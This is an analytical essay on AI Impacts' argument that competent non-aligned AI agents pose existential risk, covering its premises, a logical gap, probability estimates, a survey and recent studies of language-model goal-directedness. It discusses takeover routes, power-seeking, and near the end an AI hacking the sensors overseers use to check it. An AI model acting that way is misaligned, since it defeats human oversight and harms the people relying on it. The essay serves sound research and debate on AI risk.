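# AI Impacts' "Argument for AI x-risk from competent malign agents"

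## What the page argues and where it came from

The argument for AI x-risk from competent malign agents is one of the most common arguments for expecting advanced AI to lead to catastrophe. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its influence over its future. In outline, the argument is that some very capable AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will be about as bad for humans as extinction, and that the systems will be able to achieve them. AI Impacts' wiki page *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, written mainly by Katja Grace, who researches the future impacts of AI, sets the argument out premise by premise. She and her two co-authors call it "suggestive but not watertight", and they list seven counterarguments.

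AI Impacts is a small research project that Grace started in 2014 with Paul Christiano, who later went to the Alignment Research Center. By its own account, the project grew out of an experiment in using structured arguments to rank charitable causes. The founders turned to AI when they saw how little research there was on it, and at the same time they dropped the structured format because it was too fragile. Much of the project's work since then has been empirical, such as surveying machine-learning researchers and looking for past technologies that advanced in sudden jumps. The page, which argues for catastrophe from three premises, is something of a return to the structured format.

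### From essay to wiki page

Grace (2022) published the argument in nearly its present form on 31 August 2022, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The essay first outlines the case, which she had pieced together from her reading and from conversations among people who worry about AI risk, and then gives a much longer list of holes in it. She explained that she wanted to get readers' feedback on the arguments as a step toward writing wiki pages about them, and warned that she had not reviewed the literature.

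In a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Katja Grace said the effort began more than ten years earlier, when people worried about AI first urged her to take up the subject and she started trying to understand their arguments clearly. She put the more provocative parts into a blog post to get some feedback. She thought this had gone relatively well, and she still had not finished the wiki pages.

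One of those pages was AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, which other pages of the wiki link to as "competent malign agents". AI Impacts dates that version's last edit to 26 September 2023. AI Impacts' companion page *Scenario* describes malign agents as systems that "do not want the same things as humans" and therefore bring about a future that humans would not choose. The argument involves no ill will. A system devoted to making paperclips would count even if it had no feelings about people.

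The current version of the page drops the word. Grace last edited it on 26 September 2024, a year to the day after the older one, and it credits Nathan Young and Josh Hart as other authors. The new name came in during the summer of 2024. The companion page still had "malign" when Grace edited it on 15 July. On 13 August, Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, put "competent non-aligned agents" at the head of their list. (The ten are different lines of reasoning, they note, but often not independent ones, since several lead to the same scenario by way of different concepts.)

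The assumptions, premises and counterarguments are almost word for word the same in both versions, and the page still has a banner marking it as incomplete. The current version also quotes Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom as people who probably endorse the argument, and a footnote gives Young's confidence in this as 80% on average. In May 2026, Grace wrote in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* that a short account of the case was one of the very high priorities she kept putting off. She recommended a podcast version by the NPR journalist Ben Bradford in the meantime.

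### The assumptions, the premises and the conclusion

The argument starts from two assumptions. The first is that humanity will at some point develop superhuman AI, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can match any human at nearly every task and clearly outdoes people at some of them. The second, labeled "inaction", is that nobody will take further special action to reduce existential risk from such systems. Grace assumes inaction, without predicting it, because she wants the argument to help people decide whether to make an effort, and they need to know what would happen if they didn't. "By default" in the conclusion means without this further effort, so someone who expects a large and successful safety effort can accept the whole argument.

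The premises are these:

I. If humanity develops superhuman AI, at least some of these systems are likely to be goal-directed, meaning they systematically choose actions that make some states of the world more likely than others.

II. If people build goal-directed superhuman AI systems, the outcomes those systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction.

III. If most superhuman AI systems have bad goals, then things are very likely to turn out badly.

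Grace concludes that creating superhuman AI is likely, by default, to lead to a future as bad as extinction. She gives separate reasons for each premise, and most of the seven counterarguments apply to one premise in particular.

### Weaker wording than in 2022

The wording of the premises differs from that of the 2022 essay in ways that are easy to miss.

| | 2022 essay | Wiki page |
|---|---|---|
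| Premise I: which systems are likely to be goal-directed | "any given system" | "at least some" |
| Premise II: how bad their preferred outcomes are | about as bad as "an empty universe" | as bad as "human extinction" |
| Premise III: the condition | most *goal-directed* superhuman systems have bad goals | most superhuman systems have bad goals |
| Objections | sixteen | seven |

The first two changes make the argument easier to defend. The new premise I is true if even a couple of systems are goal-directed, whereas the old one covered any given system. Human extinction is also arguably a weaker conclusion than an empty universe, since a world without people might still contain animals, or AI systems whose existence is worth something.

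Of the essay's sixteen objections, two were against the first premise, four against the second, nine against the third and one against the argument as a whole. The wiki page lists seven, some selected from the sixteen and others made by merging them. It has no separate entry for the objection that AI systems might care only about the near future, or for the objection that employers would hesitate to rely on systems they could not trust. It also leaves out the useful sketches with which Grace ended nearly every objection in the essay, describing what the world might look like if that objection turned out to matter.

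The third change is the loss of one compound adjective. It looks like tidying, but it leaves a hole in the logic.

### From "some" to "most"

Under premise I, some systems are goal-directed, and under premise II, the goals of those systems are bad. Premise III assumes that *most* superhuman systems have bad goals, which doesn't follow from the first two premises.

Suppose developers build 100 superhuman AI systems, of which ten are goal-directed and 90 are tools that follow instructions and have no goals of their own. Premise I is true in this world. Suppose premise II is also true in its strongest form, so all ten goal-directed systems have goals as bad as extinction. Only 10 of the 100 systems then have bad goals, which is not most of them, so premise III does not apply. The conclusion does not follow, because all three premises could be true and the future could still turn out fine.

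The 2022 wording did not have this problem, because its third premise concerned most *goal-directed* systems, and ten out of ten is most. Restoring the adjective would fix the logic, but premise III would then amount to the claim that ten hostile systems among 90 obedient ones would very likely be enough to take the future away from humans. That is much harder to believe than the same claim about a world with 60 or 70 hostile systems.

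Whether ten bad systems would be enough depends on how the takeover happens. AI Impacts describes a fast route, in which a single system wipes people out because it is vastly more capable than humanity or has some very destructive technology. One bad system is enough for that, so the condition in premise III is stronger than it needs to be. On the slow route, AI systems accumulate power and resources over time, and the proportion of bad systems presumably matters a lot. Grace also observes that different developers can give their systems different goals and that the more successful kinds of system will spread, with no guarantee that the safer kinds will be cheaper or more popular. This selection might turn ten bad systems into sixty, but she doesn't estimate how strong it would be.

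Counting systems is probably the wrong measure, because ten systems might run on most of the world's computing hardware or have the other 90 working for them. In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace preferred to compare how much cognitive labour (useful thinking by people or machines) goes toward different sets of goals. She pointed out that even a misaligned system may have to spend much of its thinking on what humans want so that they keep running it.

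The first counterargument on the page is that whether the argument succeeds is "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". According to AI Impacts, the answer depends on how much badly motivated AI there is, how its goals differ from human ones, how much smarter it is than everyone else, how easily and cheaply it can cause destruction, and how goal-directed a system has to be before there is a problem. The shift from "some" to "most" in the premises is an example of a missing quantity. An earlier, more cautious summary, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (June 2024), partly avoids this problem. It says that the "aggregate goals" of such systems "may tend to be bad" and concludes that there is "some chance" of a future opposed to human welfare.

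### How strong the conclusion is

The heading over the conclusion includes the word "likely", but that applies only if the premises are true. AI Impacts concedes a few lines later that it is not clear how likely the premises are. Each appears to have substantial probability, so the conclusion appears to have "non-negligible probability". Someone who reads only the heading will mistake the conditional claim for the overall one. In their short summary, Grace and Young state without hedging that humans "won't figure out" how to give AI systems compatible goals, and that AIs will primarily control the future.

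Some invented numbers show how far apart "likely" and "non-negligible" can be. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that goal-directed superhuman systems appear in dangerous numbers. Given that, suppose there is a 0.5 chance that their goals are as bad as extinction, and given both, a 0.5 chance that they take control. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. The catastrophe is therefore unlikely, even though each step is at least as likely as not, but a one-in-five risk to everyone's future is still enormous. For the catastrophe to be likely, the steps have to be much more probable. At 0.95 each, the product is about 0.86, and if all three are below roughly 0.79, it is under one half.

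The second and third figures have to be conditional on the steps before them. Developers who fail to give AI systems decent goals may also be slow to notice those systems gaining power, in which case multiplying unconditional guesses would give too low an answer.

Grace has put her own numbers on a chain of this kind. In *AI Probability Trees*, an interview with Young about what might happen by 2040, she gave:

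- 50% to AI tools that could run a civil service department with a hundredth of the people
- 70%, in those worlds, to goal-directed AI controlling the majority of resources
- 90% to such AI achieving its goals
- 50% to the majority of AI-controlled resources going to bad goals

The product is just under 16%, and a small allowance for policies that delay AI brings it to about 15%. The second factor is in effect a "most" premise, measured in resources, so her version of the argument does not have the gap described above. The wiki page assumes superhuman AI and inaction, so a fairer comparison leaves out the first factor and the policy allowance. The remaining factors, 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5, give about 32%. The comparison is still rough, because a system that can run a department need not beat people at nearly everything. The inputs also partly depend on the result, since Grace began with 25% for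 bad goals and doubled it because the results seemed too low overall.

Her best-known figure is probably from the 2023 Hear This Idea interview, where she put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 19%, a number she had partly calculated and partly guessed. She added that her estimate might have risen since, though that might just be visceral fear. The figure is more than three years old and is best read as what one careful sceptic of the argument thought at the time. Even so, she considered a roughly one-in-five chance "pretty bad" and a reason to keep working on the problem.

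How far the argument should persuade someone also depends on how likely they already thought its conclusion was. The AI Impacts scenario page ranks it as the most suggestive of the arguments for AI agents taking control of the future, but cautions that the destruction of everything is very implausible, so the burden of proof is high.

### The survey of 500 people

In 2024 Grace and Young tried their arguments out on the American public, at first to see whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade other people. Grace reported the results that September in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describing the poll as small and scrappy, without careful analysis or error checking.

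About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the arguments were about risk. The eleventh was a control that had the same introduction but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

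People were fairly worried before they read anything, with a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. In the main round, 65% kept their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3%. The argument from competent non-aligned agents came out in the middle, along with two others about bad new agents. Three arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates more: that AI could empower people whose ideal future others would find catastrophic, that it could speed up the development of dangerous technologies, and that events could move too fast for humans to steer. The arguments from poorly understood systems, from competition and from the size of AI's impact did worse, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst.

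That ranking is too uncertain to rely on. If the 500 people were spread evenly, only about 45 read each argument. The control argument ranked third from the bottom for raising estimates but third from the top for being compelling, so it is hard to know what the ratings measured. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that the music argument might have been rated compelling because it is a good argument that AI will contribute to music. Another noted that the expert-opinion argument mentioned a figure of around 5%, which would lower the estimates of anyone who had started higher.

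The oddest result came from the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged, and many of those who lowered theirs said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. Forty people is a small sample, but the wiki page has the same layout, with seven counterarguments below the conclusion, and it may well leave some readers less worried than before.

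## First premise: some superhuman AI systems will pursue goals

The first premise requires only a weak form of goal-directedness. In a footnote, AI Impacts says it intends "goal-directed" to be weaker than having a consistent utility function, which is a single scoring of outcomes that accounts for all of an agent's choices. It gives humans as an example of creatures that are goal-directed but inconsistent. In the Allais paradox, many people take a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people then prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No way of scoring the three sums gives both choices the higher average score. People still count as goal-directed because they bring about certain outcomes fairly reliably.

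Premise I is hard to deny if so little counts as pursuing a goal, but the rest of the argument seems to need something stronger. In her 2022 essay, Grace identifies utility maximisation, always taking the action with the highest expected score, as the kind of goal-directedness that makes a large class of goals deadly. A utility maximiser has reason to control anything that helps it bring about the outcome it wants. Humans and horses pass up most chances to gain such control. The dispute is therefore mainly about how strongly superhuman systems will pursue their goals.

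### Three reasons to expect goals

AI Impacts gives three reasons for the premise. (AI Impacts' *Will advanced AI be agentic?*, which should hold the longer treatment, has been a stub since 2023 and lists the same three.)

One reason is economic. If people can give a system an objective and have it do the rest, they save the labour of working out what to do. Grace points out that a system without goals might do almost the same thinking, but a person would have to look at the objective, choose the steps and ask for each one. AI Impacts expects that tools without goals cannot save all of this labour. It also expects the case for goal-directed systems to look stronger than it is, so developers may build more of them than they need. The engineer Eric Drexler disagrees. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024),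 he holds that developers can and should build advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense.

Goals might also arise by accident. If pursuing goals is a good way to do a complicated task, training a system on that task may produce goal pursuit even if nobody wanted it. Grace didn't know what kind of entity machine learning most naturally produces, but in 2022 she guessed it was something closer to a bundle of reflexes, at least for the systems of the time.

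The remaining reason is that a system with some goals may become more strongly goal-directed over time. This claim rests on coherence arguments, which matter most once the main objection has been raised.

### Horses and thermostats

That objection is the fourth counterargument on the page, that the goal-directedness people will pay for may not be the zealous kind. AI Impacts observes that horses are weakly agentic, and that they are plausibly worth much more than they would be if they zealously optimised for something.

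Grace's essay describes a range of systems from a thermostat to an exact utility maximiser. A thermostat with a better algorithm is slightly further along, followed by one that also manages the windows intelligently. A system far along the range keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the local culture and building a mining empire. No physical system reaches the far end, because exact utility maximisation takes too much computation, and Grace calls everything short of it, including people, a pseudo-agent. She suspects that a single range is too simple, because how consistently a system evaluates its options and how much it tends to make itself more consistent may be separate matters.

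Her objection depends on *weak* pseudo-agents, which reliably promote some outcome but don't look for new ways to achieve it or change themselves to achieve it better. She imagines a machine that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough rules, it could reliably tidy a house. Nothing would push it to become more coherent, because none of its rules are about changing its rules.

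Grace thinks that users who fear side effects would prefer such a machine to a maximiser. If utility maximisers tend to do terrible things whenever their goals are slightly off, they will also do many smaller unwelcome things, and customers will notice. She compares these customers to employers, who often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. On this view, the more dangerous maximisers are, the less demand there is for them. But demand falls only if buyers notice the harms and care about them. Grace concedes that some of the side effects will fall on other people, so the market will probably settle on more agency than is good for society.

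### Coherence arguments and the fruit cycle

Coherence arguments count against this view, because they suggest that a weakly goal-directed agent won't stay that way. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online explanation of the idea, opens by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. The usual answer is that an agent that violates expected utility theory does worse by its own standards.

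Grace's example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap the apple for a pear and another penny to swap the pear for an orange. It will then trade the orange for a banana at no charge, and pay a third penny to swap the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again but is three pence poorer, and it would make the same trades again.

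The agent notices that it prefers oranges to pears when it compares them directly, but pears to oranges when it reasons by way of apples and bananas, so it decides to value the two equally. It is now indifferent among bananas, oranges and pears, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace calls the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones. That is slightly harsh, since each cycle of trades now costs the agent two pence instead of three, but the agent can still repeat the cycle forever. Reversing its preference for pears over apples would have fixed the problem. Grace acknowledges that useless repairs like this one are probably rarer than useful ones.

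A defender can answer that the outcome doesn't depend on any single repair. An AI that rewrites itself quickly and often will continue until it finds nothing left to fix, and a coherent agent is a natural endpoint. This is a fair answer for systems that developed by rewriting themselves, but it is much weaker for systems that developers train, sell and replace, since what customers will tolerate may shape those more than the pressure to avoid money pumps does.

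The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have also each criticised the coherence argument. As Bales and colleagues note, both argue that the link between avoiding manipulation and maximising expected utility is less direct than simple versions of the argument assume. Being exploitable does an agent no harm unless somebody exploits it. Company boards that vote by majority can have inconsistent preferences. For example, if three directors rank three plans XYZ, YZX and ZXY, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Yet competition has not driven boards to give up voting. Consistency also takes computation that an agent could use for something else, and it doesn't protect the agent from a swindler who lies.

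A deeper problem is that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility. The fruit trader might have a utility function that scores a pear highest at noon, an orange at one o'clock and an apple at three. Calling an agent a utility maximiser predicts its behaviour only if we also specify what its utility function is about, and an agent whose function scores how it acts, for example whether it follows instructions, needn't seek resources. There is still some pressure toward the maximising end of the range. Grace points out that this pressure has a finite strength, and that some level of goal-directedness is enough for disaster. Without measuring both, nobody can say whether the pressure will produce that level in time.

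### Replies to the objection

Some of Grace's critics accept that weak pseudo-agents are possible but argue that this doesn't reduce the risk much. One reply, which doesn't rely on utility functions, is to call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, whatever goes on inside it, and then ask how hard that objective is. Following a rulebook might be enough to drive a car across town. But nobody knows how to prevent all disease, so a system that reliably did it would have to find the "new and strange routes" that Grace doesn't expect from weak pseudo-agents. Many such routes involve gathering resources or manipulating people. Competition makes objectives harder still. For example, an election is harder to win when the opponent has an equally good AI.

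I think this reply works against the tidying machine. A "reliable but unimaginative" system can only do so much, and people will want more. But the reply doesn't show that every new route is dangerous. A proof of an unproved theorem is a route nobody has taken, and every step is mathematics. It is an open question how much of what people want is like that, and how much requires steering governments, markets and rivals.

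A blunter reply to Grace is that narrow systems that don't optimise can exist but won't matter. This is just an assertion unless the argument from difficulty supports it, because in the world Grace describes, such systems could be doing most of the work.

Another reply is that the more groups build advanced AI, the more likely it is that one of them builds a zealous system, whatever most customers want. This is a good reason for the page's weaker wording, "at least some". But it leaves open whether a single zealous system could overcome everyone else, including all the moderate AI systems. Those systems might be bad at stopping it if they are moderate because they don't plan far ahead.

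### The 2022 forecasts and the agents of 2026

Grace sketched two worlds in which her doubts about goal-directedness matter. In one, AI systems with assorted goals are everywhere. They trade stocks, direct traffic and try to make Walmart profitable. They plan strategically but rarely do anything shocking, because shocking behavior isn't part of the pattern their designers gave them. In the other, most demand is for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which transform an input in a known way, and systems as agentic as humans are a small part of the economy.

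The second sketch has become much less plausible. By late 2026, AI agents that write software and operate computers are in wide use, and developers build them largely out of language models, the kind of system Grace offered as the alternative. Bales and colleagues had already cited an early example, Auto-GPT, which added internet access and other abilities to ChatGPT. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tests agents that use computers for "blind goal-directedness", and separately scores whether an agent forms undesirable intentions and whether it carries them out.

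The economic reason for premise I has held up well. The first sketch is also much closer to the present, since many agents are plainly trying to do things, mostly what their users asked for. This shows that people will pay for useful agents. It is weaker evidence that far more capable agents would stay moderate, because today's agents may be unable to build the mining empire.

### Do current models have coherent preferences?

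Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that language models' stated preferences were surprisingly consistent. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then checked random sets of three for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the rate in the largest models was under 1%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports high transitivity, from 0.957 to 1.000, across open-weight and frontier models.

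Stricter tests find less consistent preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items on each of four tasks, and recorded how often each item won. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, a single ranking with equal noise on every item implies that it picks A over C at least 80% of the time. On nearly every task, the models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain. In dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did, much as with the company board.

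These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues' model lets the noise differ from outcome to outcome, so a single ranking could break the 80% rule, although it couldn't produce a cycle like the runaway-car one. The models that Chawla and colleagues tested also broke the rule when comparing city populations, which have a correct ranking, so some of the violations probably reflect ignorance.

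Other results from 2026 are also mixed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral choices each, and 36 of the 60 results fitted a single ranking of principles. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function fitted six models' numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels. But the models were estimating what somebody else would want, so these judgments are only indirect evidence about the models' own goals.

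### Do the preferences drive behaviour?

Someone could rank 500 outcomes with perfect consistency and still do nothing to bring any of them about. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour by asking models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time, but this still only tests their answers to questions.

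Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted preference rankings for seven models, which correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in some cases and low in others. AI judges that weren't told the prize compared over 8,400 pairs of entries. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the models to do well, those entries won 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement.

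This is the most informative of the preference studies, and it is evidence against zeal in these models. A maximiser that believed the offer would have worked harder for the outcome it ranked higher. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore the prize. When the prize was a harmful cause, their entries got worse and won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated cause. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games, where preferences fitted to a model's answers mispredicted its final-round choices, most consistently about its own payoff.

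Pursuing an assigned task is closer to the agency that customers pay for. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully models use their abilities on a given task, and finds that most fall short of full goal-directedness. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. This habit of collecting keys it didn't need makes the model look rather like one of Grace's weak pseudo-agents, though the evidence comes from one small model in simple mazes.

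### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models fail in the same way each time, as a system with the wrong goal should, or differently each time, as a muddled one should. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times per question, and split the error into bias (the consistent part) and variance (the scatter). The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Bigger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions but less consistently on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisier. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

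Their measure of incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. If a model's bias term falls from 6 to 0.5 and its variance from 4 to 1.5, both kinds of error have shrunk, but variance now makes up 75% of the total instead of 40%. An excellent maximiser that occasionally made a random slip would score as very incoherent. The result is therefore good evidence about how 2025 models fail at useful work, but much weaker evidence that zealous systems won't appear.

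The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had rewarded roughly the right things. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, that mistake will come to cause most of the error as models improve.

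## Second premise: those goals will be about as bad as human extinction

Grace is fairly hopeful about this part of the argument, and said in the 2023 Hear This Idea interview that it seemed reasonably plausible that AI systems would end up without terrible goals. The opposing argument is that most goals, if pursued hard enough, leave no room for people. She questions how far a trained system's goals will be from human ones, and how much difference people can live with.

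### Why the goals might be bad

AI Impacts first argues that it is hard to find a goal that is both useful and safe. Nobody has a description of what any person or group wants, or a practical way to write one, and goals that differ from human goals seem likely to conflict with them intensely. Developers can define some goals that keep a system's behaviour very constrained, but AI Impacts expects such systems to be worth little and so doesn't expect people to build them.

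Useful goals that are dangerous look much easier to find than useful goals that are safe. Suppose company.com gives an advanced AI the sole objective of increasing the company's revenue. This might be very good for company.com for a time, but the system would keep gathering resources and power. It would have no scruples, and would obey a law only while the penalty for breaking it outweighed the gain.

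Developers may also be unable to give a system the goal they have chosen. They have no procedure for doing so, and AI Impacts holds that machine learning will generally produce goals other than the ones used in training. This weakens the company.com example, because a firm that can't reliably instil any goal can't reliably instil the goal of increasing revenue. AI Impacts answers that the system would then have some other goal, which would also be dangerous, but this follows only if most goals are dangerous.

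Even if developers could choose goals freely, competition might still favour the less safe systems. AI Impacts thinks this is more likely than not but gives no evidence. When interviewers suggested to Grace that selection would favour systems with long-term goals, she replied that the same reasoning would predict a world full of far-sighted animals, whereas people have bred many cows because they like to eat them.

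### Red things and cubes

The claim that most goals are dangerous rests mainly on convergent incentives, the reasons to seek resources, knowledge and power that come with almost any final goal. Grace explains them with two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. They seem to have no reason to fight, since everything could be a red cube.

But painting and cutting both take energy. If there are 100 units of energy and each project needs 60, they can't both finish. So the painter and the cutter each have a reason to control the supply, learn how to get more out of it, and keep the other away from it, even though neither objects to the other's goal. If the painter is a powerful AI and the cutter is humanity, people lose out on energy they need for food and heating.

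Grace allows for exceptions. An AI whose goal is easy to satisfy completely, or concerns only the near future, has little reason to control everything.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the idea more formally. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He finds that the agent would lean toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, or offer more choices later, but he finds no general lean toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. For example, an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources, because that would delay the milk.

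Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is somewhat more favorable to the thesis. He defines power by the range of results an agent can bring about, which may be certain or probabilistic. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first allows everything the second does and more. If the first option widens the range of results in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely look like this, since nearly every option rules something out.

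He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. For example, with ten possible outcomes, option A might let the agent rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. Option B might let it raise any one outcome to a probability of 25% and leave the others at about 8.3% each. An agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes and hates the tenth will choose A, because A rules out the bad outcome and B leaves an 8.3% chance of it. An agent that cares about only one outcome will choose B, because its chance of success is 25% under B and 11% under A. Which option is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goals, which are unknown.

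The result changes if an agent can gain near-absolute power. It could then bring about almost any outcome, so it would have little reason not to take that power unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would badly set back its goals. Tarsney thinks convergent incentives may be relatively uninformative in a world of many agents where none can get that much power. The second premise therefore depends partly on the third, because the easier it is for AI systems to take control, the more goals make doing so worthwhile.

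Both analyses assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which is more than the first premise establishes. They also treat its goals as random. Gallow sets aside the fair objection that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

### Whether takeover is worth the trouble

Power can be useful to an agent that has no good reason to pursue it. Gallow would find a billion dollars helpful, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, given the time it would take and the probability of failure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws the same distinction between what would help achieve a goal and what an agent with that goal will do.

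Grace had made the point in 2022 with her own wish for some good romance. Taking over the universe would help, but it would be extremely hard and require enormous resources, so she spends very little of her time on it. Takeover would presumably be easier for an AI, but it would have to be so much easier that the plan went from laughable to obviously best. She also imagines superintelligent systems that try to increase Amazon's market share, more or less legally. In this scenario, people buy far too much from Amazon, but killing everyone never looks like the best way to increase sales.

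Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a nation-state can seek power without destroying its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least modestly about the people who live in them. AI systems might likewise want power, but not strongly enough to want humanity gone.

One could answer that takeover would have only small downsides for a superintelligent system. Gallow objects that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so this answer already assumes something about the system's desires. That seems right about downsides in general, but it is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that a more capable system is less likely to fail at takeover. A lower risk of failure makes an attempt more attractive for any goal that success would serve.

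Whether an AI has reason to seek power also depends on how far ahead its goals extend. Someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't leave to earn money for better chess lessons. Grace notes that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so there may not be much demand for AI systems with very long horizons, and it isn't clear that training for short-term goals would produce long-term ones. Her critics reply that a few years is long enough, because if an AI could take over the world within a year, doing so might be the natural first step in a three-year plan. Short horizons are therefore reassuring only if they are shorter than the time a takeover would take.

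### How close is close enough?

The fifth counterargument on the AI Impacts page starts from the fact that human values vary. If an AI's values fell within the human range, a future under its control would be no worse, on average, than one controlled by other people. Even one person might reach different values after long reflection, depending on how the reflection went.

Grace draws a larger region around this one, for agents whose goals are bad but whose circumstances give them reason to behave well. Particularly evil people usually don't do anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. She expects this outer region to be smaller for more capable creatures.

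Grace uses *d* for the distance between the values people train an AI to have and the values it ends up with. Safety doesn't require *d* to be zero, so pessimists need to show that *d* will be too large, not just that alignment will be imperfect, and nobody knows how large is too large. Grace adds that the region of safe values might have no width in some directions, in which case even a tiny error in one of them would be catastrophic.

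She has several reasons to expect a small *d*. More training data reduces it. If people also learn their values largely from examples, the differences among humans come from a similar process, and developers could probably make AI learn values more accurately. She also can't think of a value system that would be disastrous yet close enough to a human one for training to produce it by mistake. An AI might care slightly too much about satisfaction and slightly too little about joy, but it is hard to see that as the loss of everything valuable.

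Grace disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2009 that value is fragile. He suggested that if someone left boredom out of an AI's values, its ideal future might be one excellent moment on repeat. Grace answers that deleting a whole component is a strange test of fragility. Human faces are fragile in that sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong at once. But an image generator trained on photographs doesn't forget the nose the way a child drawing from memory does. Leaving out boredom is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing down human values from memory, and she guesses that writing them down seemed closer to the plan in 2009.

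The analogy is good evidence that complexity alone won't keep machines from learning human values. Her critics mostly accept this but think the problem has a different source.

### Small errors and hacked sensors

Some of them concede that a small *d* is harmless if it is small everywhere. Let U be the true value of each outcome and V the AI's slightly wrong version, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Call the truly best outcome *a*, and the one the AI ranks highest *b*. Then:

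- U(*b*) is at least V(*b*) − ε, because the two scores differ by at most ε.
- V(*b*) is at least V(*a*), because the AI prefers *b*.
- V(*a*) is at least U(*a*) − ε, again because of the bound.

Together these give U(*b*) ≥ U(*a*) − 2ε. However powerful the AI is, letting it choose costs at most 2ε.

What the critics fear is a proxy that is nearly right in ordinary cases and wildly wrong in a few. Their main example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, so that all seems well when it isn't. With invented numbers:

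| Outcome | True value | Proxy value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things go very well | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Things go fairly well | 90 | 91 | 1 |
| The AI hacks the sensors | 0 | 101 | 101 |

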